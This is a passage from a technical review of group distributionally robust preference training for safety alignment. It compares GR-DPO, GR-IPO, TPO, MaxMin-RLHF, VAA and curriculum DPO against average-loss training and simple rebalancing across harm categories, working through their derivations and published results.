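Ramesh and colleagues prove that GR-DPO's worst-group loss approaches its best possible value at the same $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate that Sagawa and colleagues proved for group DRO. The proof assumes that the loss is convex, non-negative, bounded and not too steep, and that the parameters stay within a bounded convex region. The result holds on average over the random draws and again covers only the averaged parameters, but the algorithm returns the final ones.

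The DPO loss satisfies these conditions if training changes only the model's last layer and the frozen reference model gives every answer the same probability. The model's preference between two answers then depends linearly on the trained parameters, which makes the loss convex. The proof does not cover Ramesh and colleagues' language model experiment, because they tuned all the layers with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the existing weights.

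The full bound is also proportional to $\sqrt{N/N_{\min}}$, where $N_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. Ramesh and colleagues analyze a variant that samples each of the $K$ groups equally often, which replaces $N/N_{\min}$ with $K$ in the bound. The variant's bound is never worse, because the smallest group can't have more than $1/K$ of the data. For three categories with shares of 80%, 15% and 5%, $N/N_{\min}$ is 20 and $K$ is 3, so the main algorithm, which samples groups in proportion to their size, needs nearly seven times as many steps for the same guarantee. They still chose proportional sampling because it was the most numerically stable.

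### The squared loss and the mixing parameter

DPO treats the preferred answer in each pair as certain to win, so its loss keeps falling as $h$ grows without limit. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) sets a finite target instead. Its loss for a pair is

$$\ell_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,$$

which is lowest when $h$ equals $1/(2\beta)$ and rises again beyond that point. GR-IPO minimizes the largest of the groups' average IPO losses.

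The squared loss makes one special case easy to solve. If only the last layer changes, and the weights $q_k$ stay fixed for the moment, the best parameters are the solution of a weighted linear regression:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,(S^\top W S)^{-1} S^\top W \mathbf{1}.$$

Each row of $S$ is the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected answers in one pair, and $W$ is a diagonal matrix that gives each pair the weight $q_k/N_k$. The algorithm alternates between updating the group weights and solving this regression exactly, so the model's parameters need no learning rate.

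For developers who find the pure worst-group objective too conservative, Ramesh and colleagues offer a mixture:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_k \mu_k L_k + \chi \max_k L_k = \max_{q\in\Delta}\sum_k \big[(1-\chi)\mu_k + \chi q_k\big] L_k.$$

The fixed weights $\mu_k$ may be the training shares or equal shares, and $\chi$ ranges from 0 (the average) to 1 (the worst group only). On the right-hand side, every category has a weight of at least $(1-\chi)\mu_k$. Take the earlier losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 on fraud, hate and self-harm, with the training shares as $\mu_k$ and $\chi = 0.2$. The effective weights are then 64%, 12% and 24%, and the objective is 0.392. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work.

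### Synthetic groups and survey answers

The synthetic experiments replace the language model with a small linear model that chooses among eight actions. Two groups have different reward functions, and the training data consist of 300 pairs of actions. Ramesh and colleagues made the groups unequal in size (20% and 80%), made one group harder to learn by changing the kinds of actions that the pairs compare, or did both. They ran each method with 20 random seeds and compared the robust methods with ordinary DPO and IPO, and with versions that weight each pair by the inverse of its group's size, a form of fixed rebalancing.

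The robust methods had clearly lower worst-group losses than either alternative when the groups differed in both size and difficulty. When the groups differed only in size, the advantage over fixed rebalancing was small, and in one variant GR-IPO only matched it. Fixed rebalancing has no effect when groups are the same size, but the robust methods could still respond to a difference in difficulty.

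A lower worst-group loss sometimes came with worse choices. In a variant where both groups had the same features and one group was harder, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO but chose actions that fell further short of the best available reward. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. GR-DPO had the lowest worst-group reward error in that test.

They then fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on multiple-choice survey questions. The groups were respondents from five countries: Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). The preferred answer was the country's most popular option, and the rejected answer was a random other option. After one round of supervised fine-tuning, they trained with either IPO or GR-IPO, so the experiment does not test GR-DPO. Averaged over five seeds, GR-IPO had a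 lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst group than IPO, and the five groups' losses were closer together.

GR-IPO put more weight on groups 2 and 5, which also had the lowest accuracy before preference training. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. In that case, the adaptive weights responded to difficulty, while fixed, equal weights meant to correct for group size would have reduced the emphasis on both countries. Japan has the most data of the five, and Egypt has nearly as much as Nigeria.

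The comparison has some weaknesses, though. It included no rebalanced IPO model, and only a tenth of the data went to testing, which leaves about 31 questions for China. Ramesh and colleagues also lowered IPO's learning rate when the average group loss stopped improving, but lowered GR-IPO's when the worst group's loss stopped improving. Part of the gain could therefore come from tuning the learning rate for the worst group rather than from the adaptive weights.

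Ramesh and colleagues say that their approach has no significant advantage over standard methods when the groups are balanced and about equally hard. They also warn that minimax methods often improve performance on the worst group but reduce it on average or on the best group. A developer whose harm categories differ mainly in size should therefore try fixed rebalancing first.

### When the groups are harm categories

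Ramesh and colleagues mention that the data could also be grouped by topic, including helpful and harmful requests, but they tested only synthetic groups and countries, not harm categories.

The first is the group identity added to the prompt. The survey prompts named the country, as in "Opinion of people in Japan on", and a user could supply the same information later. But a person asking for help with fraud does not label the request as fraud. A model trained on labeled prompts might rely on the label and behave differently without it. A developer could run a classifier on every request and insert the predicted category, but this adds a new source of errors. It is simpler to leave the label out of the prompt and use it only to sort the training pairs. The loss and the weight updates still work, and the wording of most requests already shows which harm they involve.

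The second change concerns groups of users who want opposite answers to the same prompt. Suppose 80% prefer answer A and 20% prefer answer B, and the prompt doesn't reveal who is asking. Let $m = \beta h$ be the model's scaled preference for A. No value of $m$ can satisfy both groups. Average-loss DPO settles at $m = \log 4$, with losses of 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. GR-DPO settles at $m = 0$, where both losses are 0.69 and training has given neither answer an advantage.

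Harm categories mostly contain different prompts, so a model can learn to answer safely about fraud without becoming less safe about self-harm. Conflicts are still possible where categories overlap. For example, a question about medication doses could count as a request for health advice, where the developer wants an informative answer, or as a sign of self-harm risk, where the developer wants more caution.

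Ramesh and colleagues prove a result that makes this difference precise. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model usually maximizes its reward minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model. For each prompt, the best possible policy (the model's distribution over responses) is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

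where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula for one prompt does not involve any other prompt. If the groups have different prompts, or prompts that name the group, this policy is the best one for every group at once. It therefore maximizes both the average and the lowest group score, and making only this step robust changes nothing.

The proof assumes a policy that can respond to each prompt independently. A real model shares its parameters across prompts, is trained on limited data and stops training early. When harm categories share a consistent standard of safety, those limits are the only reason worst-category and average-loss training produce different policies. When user groups disagree, even a model without those limits would have to compromise between them.

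### TPO: limited weights, reworded prompts and doubtful labels

GR-DPO allows all the weight to move to one group but assumes that the pairs within each group are representative and correctly ranked. TPO, Jian and Yang's October 2026 method, instead limits how far the group weights can move from the training shares. It also accounts for changes in the prompts and errors in the preference labels within each group.

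TPO makes small changes to the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. Before each update, it moves the embeddings in the direction that raises the loss, with a penalty on the size of the move, and leaves the answers unchanged. This imitates differently worded requests, but Jian and Yang acknowledge that a change in the embeddings may not match every variation in real text.

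For labels, TPO supposes that up to a fraction $\rho$ of the preferences might be the wrong way round. With $m$ again the scaled margin, the DPO loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$ if the label is right and $\log(1+e^{m})$ if it is wrong, and the difference between the two is exactly $m$. The worst case within the allowed fraction is therefore

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \rho\max(m,0).$$

For $\rho$ below one half, this loss is lowest at $m = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$. The target margin is about 2.2 with $\rho = 0.1$ and about 4.6 with $\rho = 0.01$, while ordinary DPO has no finite target. The adjustment protects against pairs in which someone marked the unsafe answer as safer, but not against prompts filed under the wrong harm category, such as a fraud prompt filed under self-harm.

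Jian and Yang prove that the distance between the parameters learned from a finite dataset and the best parameters for the population shrinks at a rate of about $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of examples in the smallest group. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many examples in that group. The rate is slow because the gap in the loss shrinks at the usual rate of $n_{\min}^{-1/2}$, and converting that gap into a distance between parameters requires taking a square root. The theorem assumes a model like the last-layer case above and enough variety in the training pairs. It concerns the amount of data, whereas the $1/\sqrt{T}$ result for GR-DPO concerns the number of training steps, so more steps cannot make up for a category with too few examples.

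The experiments used short social media texts. A reward model scored each continuation for fear and anger, and an automatic clustering method sorted the pairs into six groups. The groups' training shares ranged from 40% down to 3%, and one of the tests gave all six equal shares. The published tables have no separate row for GR-DPO. The closest stand-in is a version of TPO with only the group weights switched on, which Jian and Yang say includes GR-DPO as a special case. The table gives accuracy on the worst group in the equal-shares test, averaged over three seeds:

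| Model | DPO | TPO, group weights only | Full TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 76.15% | 76.76% | 81.65% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 83.44% | 83.39% | 83.50% |

Group weights alone made almost no difference on either model. On the Qwen model, changing only the prompts produced most of the full method's gain, reaching 80.43%. On the LLaMA model, nothing helped noticeably, and the standard deviation between seeds was 1 to 2 points.

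This is weak evidence against GR-DPO, because the stand-in could move only a little weight between groups. Jian and Yang considered limits of 0.01 to 0.2 on the weight moved, but going from the training shares to equal shares requires moving 0.317. None of the permitted weightings matched the test mix, let alone put all the weight on the worst group. They also chose the settings by average accuracy, which does not favor methods that give up some average performance to improve the worst group's.

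The scores are also noisier than the variation across seeds would indicate. Full TPO's worst-group accuracy on the Qwen model was 85.12% on a test set with the training mix of groups and 81.65% on the one with equal shares. Changing the proportions of the groups should not change the accuracy within any of them, so a difference of a few points can evidently come from which examples are in the test set.

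### Maximizing the lowest reward

Before GR-DPO, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, had applied the worst-group idea to training with explicit reward models. Their objective is

$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r_u$ is a reward model for user group $u$. At each iteration, the algorithm estimates every group's score, finds the lowest one, and updates the language model to raise it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. It always trains on the lowest-scoring group outright, without gradually changing weights.

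If the user groups aren't known in advance, the algorithm first infers them. It assigns each user to the reward model that best fits that user's choices, refits each reward model to its assigned users, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. In the experiments with two groups, every user was in the correct group after four rounds.

Chakraborty and colleagues argue against using a single reward model when people disagree, because fitting one model to everybody's preferences averages them. They prove that the resulting loss to a group grows as its preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. They demonstrated this with two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. With equal numbers of users, a single reward model correctly predicted 67% of one group's preferences and 70% of the other's. At a ratio of ten to one, accuracy rose to 72% for the majority and fell to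 42%, worse than guessing, for the minority.

They then trained Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on three sets of opposing preferences. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, judged by the second group's preferences:

| Preference set | Single reward, 10:1 data | Single reward, 1:1 data | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
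| P2 | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| P3 | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

The comparison with balanced data is fairer, because MaxMin-RLHF also had equal numbers of users from both groups. In that comparison, its advantage was 2 to 8 points for the second group and 1 to 2 points for the first. The test had only 50 prompts, and if each counts once, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 7 points. MaxMin-RLHF also differed from the baseline in two ways, with two reward models as well as the worst-group rule. Comparing it with a model trained on the plain average of the two rewards would have shown how much the rule contributes.

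*MPO* (2025), which proposes combining preferences after training, criticizes the approach for requiring several reward models and a reinforcement learning run, and for being unstable when objectives compete.

One reward model can represent a single safety standard across harm categories such as fraud, hate and self-harm, so the proof about conflicting preferences doesn't apply here. But a reward model trained on pairs learns only from differences between two answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every self-harm answer wouldn't change the model's prediction for any pair, but it could stop self-harm from having the lowest average reward. The worst category would then depend on an arbitrary offset. A judge that marks each response as safe or unsafe by a fixed standard avoids this problem.

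### Category weights in policy-gradient training

The gradual weights of group DRO can replace MaxMin-RLHF's abrupt choice. Policy-gradient methods, including PPO, sample responses from the model and raise or lower their probabilities according to their advantage, which is how much better a response scored than expected. With category weights, the basic gradient is

$$\sum_k q_k\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim k,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

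where $A$ is the advantage and $x \sim k$ means a prompt drawn from category $k$. The weights follow the same exponentiated-gradient update as before, with the share of unsafe responses in each category as the loss. Prompt-GDRO, the method of Panaganti and colleagues for mathematics prompts, applies the same general idea to levels of difficulty.

Group Relative Policy Optimization estimates the advantage by comparing several responses to one prompt. The "group" in its name is this set of responses and has nothing to do with harm categories. For $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the usual formula is

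$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward, $s$ is the standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one of eight responses is safe and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the safe response has an advantage of about 2.65 and each unsafe one has about −0.38.

The category weight must multiply the advantages, not the rewards. Multiplying every reward by $q_k$ also multiplies $\bar r$ and $s$ by $q_k$, so the weight cancels out except for the effect of $\epsilon$.

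Now suppose the model gives only unsafe responses to requests about self-harm, and each earns the same reward $c$. Then $\bar r = c$, every $r_i - \bar r$ is zero, and every advantage is zero. The category's contribution to the gradient is

$$q_k \sum_{i=1}^{G} 0\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) = 0$$

for any value of $q_k$. The category most in need of training gives no signal, and no weight can amplify it. PPO does not escape this by estimating the expected reward with a separate model. If that estimate is wrong, individual advantages may differ from zero, but with a constant reward their contributions to the gradient still average to zero.

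The problem fades as safe responses become more common. If each response is safe with the same independent probability, the share of prompts that produce both safe and unsafe responses, and therefore some signal, is:

| Chance that a response is safe | 8 responses per prompt | 64 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |

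When the model has a 1% chance of giving a safe response, a larger category weight can amplify the training signal from the 8% of prompts that have one. If the chance is zero, there is no signal to amplify, and a larger weight only takes weight away from the other categories, because the weights must sum to one. For example, suppose responses in a self-harm category are always unsafe and responses in two other categories are unsafe 10% of the time. With equal starting weights and a step size of 0.1, self-harm would have 98% of the weight after 50 updates. The other two would have about 1% each, and training would nearly stop in the categories where the model could still improve. Many implementations also penalize moving away from the reference model. If the category weight also multiplies that penalty, a larger weight mainly pulls the model back toward its earlier behavior.

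Supervised fine-tuning and DPO do not have this limitation, since their data contain a safe answer even if the model would never have written one. At the start of DPO, every pair has $\sigma(-\beta h) = 0.5$ and can therefore contribute to the gradient. A developer could use either method to teach some safe behavior in every category before reinforcement learning. A reward that distinguishes degrees of harm would also help, because the least harmful of eight unsafe responses would have a positive advantage. Ramesh and colleagues' mixing parameter can limit the damage from a category that still does not improve. With three categories, equal fixed weights and $\chi = 0.5$, each category always keeps at least a sixth of the total weight.

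## Does it beat average-loss training and simple rebalancing?

No published work appears to compare group DRO with average-loss training on named harm categories. The closest evidence comes from safety data grouped in other ways and from image and text classification.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test would take one model and one set of labeled safety data and train at least three versions: one on the average loss, one with fixed, equal shares for the categories, and one with group DRO. The equal-shares version separates the effect of adapting the weights from the effect of starting them equal. Each version should get the same compute, the same number of tuning attempts, and several runs with different random seeds. The results should include the harmful response rate for every category and the over-refusal rate, since a model can lower its worst harmful response rate by refusing nearly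 everything.

The rule for choosing settings and stopping points also has to be the same. On four image and text classification datasets, Idrissi and colleagues found that choosing settings by average accuracy on held-out data, instead of worst-group accuracy, lowered the worst-group accuracy of average-loss training by 15.6 points. Switching from average-loss training to group DRO, with both tuned for the worst group, raised it by only 7.0 points. A developer with category labels might therefore gain more from using them to pick a checkpoint than from building them into the training objective.

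### Why the worst category's score misleads

Suppose a test has ten harm categories with 40 prompts each, and the model's true harmful response rate is 10% in every category. The number of harmful answers in a category averages 4 but varies by chance. If $F(m)$ is the probability that one category has at most $m$ harmful answers, the largest of the ten counts averages

$$\sum_{m\ge 0}\left(1-F(m)^{10}\right)\approx 7.1.$$

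The worst observed rate therefore averages about 18% (7.1 out of 40), even though no category has a true rate above 10%. In about a third of such tests, it would be 20% or higher.

This bias works against a method that succeeds in evening out the categories. Compare the model above with one whose true rate is 20% in one category and 5% in the other nine:

| True harmful response rates | True worst rate | Average observed worst rate |
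|---|---|---|
| 10% in all ten categories | 10% | 18% |
| 20% in one category, 5% in nine | 20% | 20% |

The real difference is 10 points, but the scores differ by only two or three. The scores are also noisy. If two models both had a true rate of 10% everywhere, the difference between their worst observed rates would have a standard deviation of about 5 points.

With 400 prompts per category, the 18% would fall to about 12%. Another remedy, which needs fewer prompts, is to use half of the prompts to find the worst category and the other half to measure its rate.

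### Two near misses with harm categories

*Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) trains with named harm categories but gives each category its own adaptive safety margin instead of a group DRO weight. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) breaks its results down by harm category but tests risk-averse training, which aims to improve the worst outcomes in general. Its robustness ratio divides the average of the worst quarter of outcomes by the average of all outcomes. On a random sample of prompts covering ten harm categories, the ratio was 0.07 to 0.36 for supervised fine-tuning and at least 0.60 in most categories for the risk-averse methods.

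The improvement was about the same size in every category. Win rates were high throughout for all the methods, and no category consistently lagged, so this experiment can't show whether extra weight would help a lagging category.

### Group DRO on safety examples that later training undoes

The closest test in safety fine-tuning is *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* by Chen, Han and colleagues (2025). They wanted to protect a model that a company has made safe and then lets customers fine-tune on their own data. A customer's data can weaken the model's safety training even when all of it is harmless, and more so when some of it is harmful.

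Chen and colleagues' method, VAA, first sorts the safety examples into two groups. They fine-tuned a safety-trained model on general instructions mixed with 10% harmful examples and repeatedly checked its answers to the original safety prompts. They labeled an example "vulnerable" if its answer changed from safe to harmful at any check, and "invulnerable" otherwise. Many of the same examples were vulnerable across different tasks and amounts of harmful data, so a company using VAA doesn't need to know in advance what its customers will train on.

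VAA then repeats the safety training from the start. At each step a sampler draws one of the two groups, and the model trains on that group's objective,

$$f_i(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_i(\theta+\epsilon_i).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the ordinary loss on group $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is a small change to the model's parameters in the direction that raises this loss fastest. The second term simulates the damage that a customer's fine-tuning might do. $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first learns the safe answers and then learns to keep them when its parameters shift. The sampling probabilities follow the exponentiated-gradient update, with each loss first divided by the probability of drawing its group, as in GDRO-EXP3.

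Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 safety examples for five epochs (passes through the data). They then played the customer, fine-tuning the model on one of four tasks with 10% harmful examples mixed in, and measured the harmful response rate on new harmful instructions:

| Customer's task | Average-loss safety training | VAA |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 32.9% | 20.0% |
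| News topics (AG News) | 33.1% | 21.1% |
| Math problems (GSM8K) | 41.6% | 31.1% |
| General instructions (AlpacaEval) | 30.5% | 27.1% |
| Mean | 34.5% | 24.8% |

The best of three earlier defenses averaged 31.3%. VAA did not make the models worse at the customers' tasks. On SST-2 it also helped when the customer's data contained no harmful examples (12.4% against 23.1%) and when 20% of the data was harmful (25.3% against 38.8%). Training with the groups found on Llama also helped Qwen2.5-7B, which had a rate of 22.1% instead of 33.1%.

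These comparisons change several things at once, so the ablations on SST-2 are more informative about group DRO:

| Version | Harmful response rate |
|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 32.9% |
| Sampling only the invulnerable group | 34.0% |
| Sampling only the vulnerable group | 29.3% |
| Inverse-frequency sampling | 28.6% |
| No grouping | 26.4% |
| VAA with 10% of the group labels swapped | 21.1% |
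| VAA | 20.0% |

The version without grouping probably kept the parameter perturbation. If so, the perturbation accounts for half of VAA's 12.9-point gain, and grouping with adaptive sampling accounts for the other half, which is still a sizable effect. The 8.6-point advantage over inverse-frequency sampling is the best evidence so far that adaptive weights can beat fixed rebalancing on safety data.

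The adaptive sampler's advantage over inverse-frequency sampling is also a little puzzling. Inverse-frequency sampling usually means drawing both groups equally often, and Chen and colleagues expect the adaptive sampler to do the same once the model has learned both groups equally well. If so, the advantage has to come from how the sampling probabilities changed earlier in training, which the published results don't show. Inverse-frequency sampling also did worse than no grouping at all, which is odd.

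Chance could explain some of this, because Chen and colleagues don't report repeated training runs. They describe a test of 1,000 instructions, but a score of 32.87% can't come from 1,000 yes-or-no judgments, and most of the main scores match fractions of 502. With about 500 prompts, the advantage over inverse-frequency sampling is roughly three standard errors. Swapping group labels worsens the score by 1.1 points, which is less than half a standard error, so the true effect could just as well be zero or several points.

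The two groups cut across kinds of harm, so each may contain examples about fraud, hate and self-harm. Chen and colleagues give no harmful response rate for any harm category, or even for the vulnerable group on its own, so VAA could have lowered the overall rate while leaving the rate for one kind of harm unchanged. VAA also needs about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, plus the trial run that sorts the examples, and the average-loss model got no extra training to make up the difference.

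### The case for simple rebalancing

Outside safety, there is much more evidence about fixed rebalancing. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset and ran every combination five times. They balanced the groups either by equal sampling or by subsampling, which discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. The table shows accuracy on the worst group:

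| Dataset | Average loss | Equal sampling | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| Mean | 73.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% | 80.5% |

Group DRO has the best mean only because of MultiNLI. Averaged over the other three datasets, it ties with equal sampling at 81.3%, slightly behind subsampling at 82.2%.

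Group DRO beat average-loss training by 28 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, but by only 1.6 and 7.2 points in Idrissi and colleagues'. Most of the change comes from stronger average-loss models, probably because Idrissi and colleagues used a wider search and chose both the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy.

MultiNLI is an exception, where group DRO beats the next best method by 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too blunt for this dataset. Negation words mislead the model on only a small part of the data, but subsampling discards about 197,000 of 206,000 sentence pairs to remove the problem. Group DRO can penalize reliance on the misleading cue without discarding so much data. Harm categories that differ in difficulty as well as size may be more like MultiNLI than like the bird photographs. This would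 fit Ramesh and colleagues' synthetic tests, where adaptive weights clearly beat rebalancing only when the groups differed in both size and difficulty.

Subsampling does surprisingly well given how little data it uses: on Waterbirds, it keeps 224 of 4,795 photographs. It also depends less on careful tuning. Without strong regularization or early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsampling, 10.3 for group DRO and 12.0 for equal sampling. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can help a maximum-margin classifier when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

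Still, developers probably shouldn't discard safety data on this scale. In the image datasets, removing examples breaks a misleading link between a background and a kind of bird. Extra fraud prompts don't necessarily create a similar link, and they may cover scams or phrasings that the remaining prompts miss.

Equal sampling doesn't permanently discard any data, but a short run can leave much of it unused. Suppose a set of 10,000 examples contains 8,000 about fraud, 1,500 about hate and 500 about self-harm. After 10,000 draws split equally among the categories, training has used only about 34% of the fraud examples, while each self-harm example has come up nearly seven times on average.

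*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) is often used as evidence against group DRO. It compared nine methods on seven image datasets, trying 20 random settings for each method and test. The whole study was repeated three times, for a total of 45,900 trained networks. Average accuracy was 67.0% for average-loss training and 65.5% for group DRO. Three quarters of that gap comes from one dataset, DomainNet, where average-loss training scored 41.2% and group DRO scored 33.7%. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports a similar result on five of the datasets, with 63.3% for average-loss training and 60.9% for group DRO, but warns that comparing methods only by their averages can mislead.

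Both studies tested the models on a kind of image that was missing from training, such as cartoons for a model trained on photographs and paintings, and group DRO showed no advantage. Group DRO isn't designed to protect unseen groups, so these results are weak evidence about its effect on a known harm category. They are better evidence about its effect on harms that the developer's taxonomy leaves out.

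### Why weights may make no difference

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, give a theoretical reason to doubt every method that reweights examples. Their result covers any procedure that gives example $i$ a weight $q_i^{(t)}$ at step $t$ and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. The weights may be fixed or adaptive, so the result applies to both fixed rebalancing and group DRO.

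The simplest case is a linear model $f(x)=\langle\theta,x\rangle$ with more parameters than training examples and a squared loss. With learning rate $\alpha$, each step is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \alpha\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\,x_i\left(f^{(t)}(x_i)-y_i\right).$$

Whatever the weights are, the step adds some combination of the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination, added to the starting parameters, fits all $n$ examples perfectly. So if the training loss goes to zero, the parameters must end up at that same point for any choice of weights, although the weights affect the path they take to it.

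A model with three parameters, all starting at zero, is trained on two examples: $x_1=(1,0,1)$ with target 1, and $x_2=(0,1,1)$ with target −1. The only combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$ that fits both targets is $x_1-x_2=(1,-1,0)$. Training reaches these parameters whether the examples are weighted equally or the second has nine times the weight of the first.

Ramesh and colleagues' regression formula for GR-IPO behaves in the same way. If there are as many parameters as preference pairs and the matrix $S$ is invertible, the weights in $W$ cancel:

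$$\frac{1}{2\beta}(S^\top W S)^{-1}S^\top W\mathbf{1} = \frac{1}{2\beta}S^{-1}\mathbf{1}.$$

GR-IPO and an unweighted regression then give identical models, as long as no group's weight is exactly zero.

Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide networks trained with the squared loss, which make nearly the same predictions under any weights that settle at positive values. For linear models with the logistic loss, which DPO uses, the parameters grow without limit but their direction converges to the same maximum-margin classifier. A penalty on large parameter changes makes a difference only if it is strong enough to hurt the fit. In wide networks with the squared loss, if the penalized model still gets its training loss below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most on the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. This helps explain why Sagawa and colleagues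 needed such strong penalties.

None of this favors fixed weights over adaptive ones. Subsampling escapes the theorem because it removes examples, which changes where training ends.

### Do the theorem's conditions hold for one to three epochs?

Zhai and colleagues mainly assume that the model is linear or a very wide fully connected network, and that training runs long enough without early stopping. A transformer language model is neither, although a pretrained one may behave roughly linearly when its weights change only slightly.

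The second assumption clearly fails in a short safety run, which stops long before the point the theorem describes. In a single epoch, the model trains on each example only once, whether or not it has learned the answer, and the loss in supervised fine-tuning usually doesn't get close to zero.

The example with two inputs shows how much this matters. With a learning rate of 0.5, the squared losses (halved, as is conventional) are:

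| Updates | Example weights | Loss on first example | Loss on second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% and 50% | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| 3 | 10% and 90% | 0.710 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 50% and 50% | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| 100 | 10% and 90% | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |

After three updates, the weights largely determine which example the model has learned. After a hundred, they no longer matter.

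Idrissi and colleagues' text experiments provide a check on real data, because their best runs stopped after about two to six epochs. On CivilComments, equal sampling beat average-loss training by 10.7 points and group DRO beat it by 8.6. On MultiNLI, the gains were 2.0 and 10.4 points, respectively. Weights can evidently matter in runs this short. The experiments also support the theorem's prediction about longer training, since worst-group accuracy peaked early and then declined with both equal sampling and group DRO.

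Zhai and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that early stopping doesn't make reweighting effective in real applications. They cite two sources, but neither settles what would happen with known harm categories. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested unfamiliar kinds of images instead of known groups. In *WILDS*, reweighting failed on many datasets but raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments by more than 10 points.

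Preference training falls somewhere in between. The DPO loss can approach zero, and developers sometimes run DPO for five epochs or more on a few thousand pairs. Category weights are likely to matter less toward the end of such a run, and developers can check for this by seeing whether every category's training loss is close to zero.

### Large gains without category weights

Even if category weights work, a simpler method may work better. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, lowered harmful response rates in nearly every category by changing the order of the training examples, without using the categories in training.

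Their method, Staged-Competence, first estimates how hard each preference pair is. The untrained model answers the prompt, and a text-similarity measure compares its answer with the safe and unsafe answers in the pair. If the model's answer is much closer to the safe one, the pair counts as easy. It then sorts the pairs by difficulty into three stages and runs DPO on each stage in turn, adding harder pairs gradually within a stage. After each stage, the newly trained model replaces the frozen reference model in the DPO loss.

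Kumar and colleagues tested three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on three sets of harmful prompts, and used GPT-4o-mini to label the category of each prompt. The table pools the three models and shows selected categories:

| Harm category | Share of training prompts | Harmful response rate, standard DPO | Harmful response rate, Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
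| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 32.6% | 8.2% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rate for malware prompts fell from 24.2% to 3.8%. Among the named harms, the worst category's rate fell from 43.5% to 18.7%. (A leftover category of prompts that were mostly not clearly harmful had higher rates, 51.8% and 32.1%.)

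The method seems to have made the models safer in general, not especially in the categories with few training examples. In categories with under 5% of the training prompts, the rate started at 29.7% and fell by 22.2 percentage points, a relative reduction of 75%. In the others, it started at 16.5% and fell by 12.1 points, a relative reduction of 73%. Kumar and colleagues emphasize that the gain was largest where training examples were scarcest, which is true in percentage points, but those categories also started out worse.

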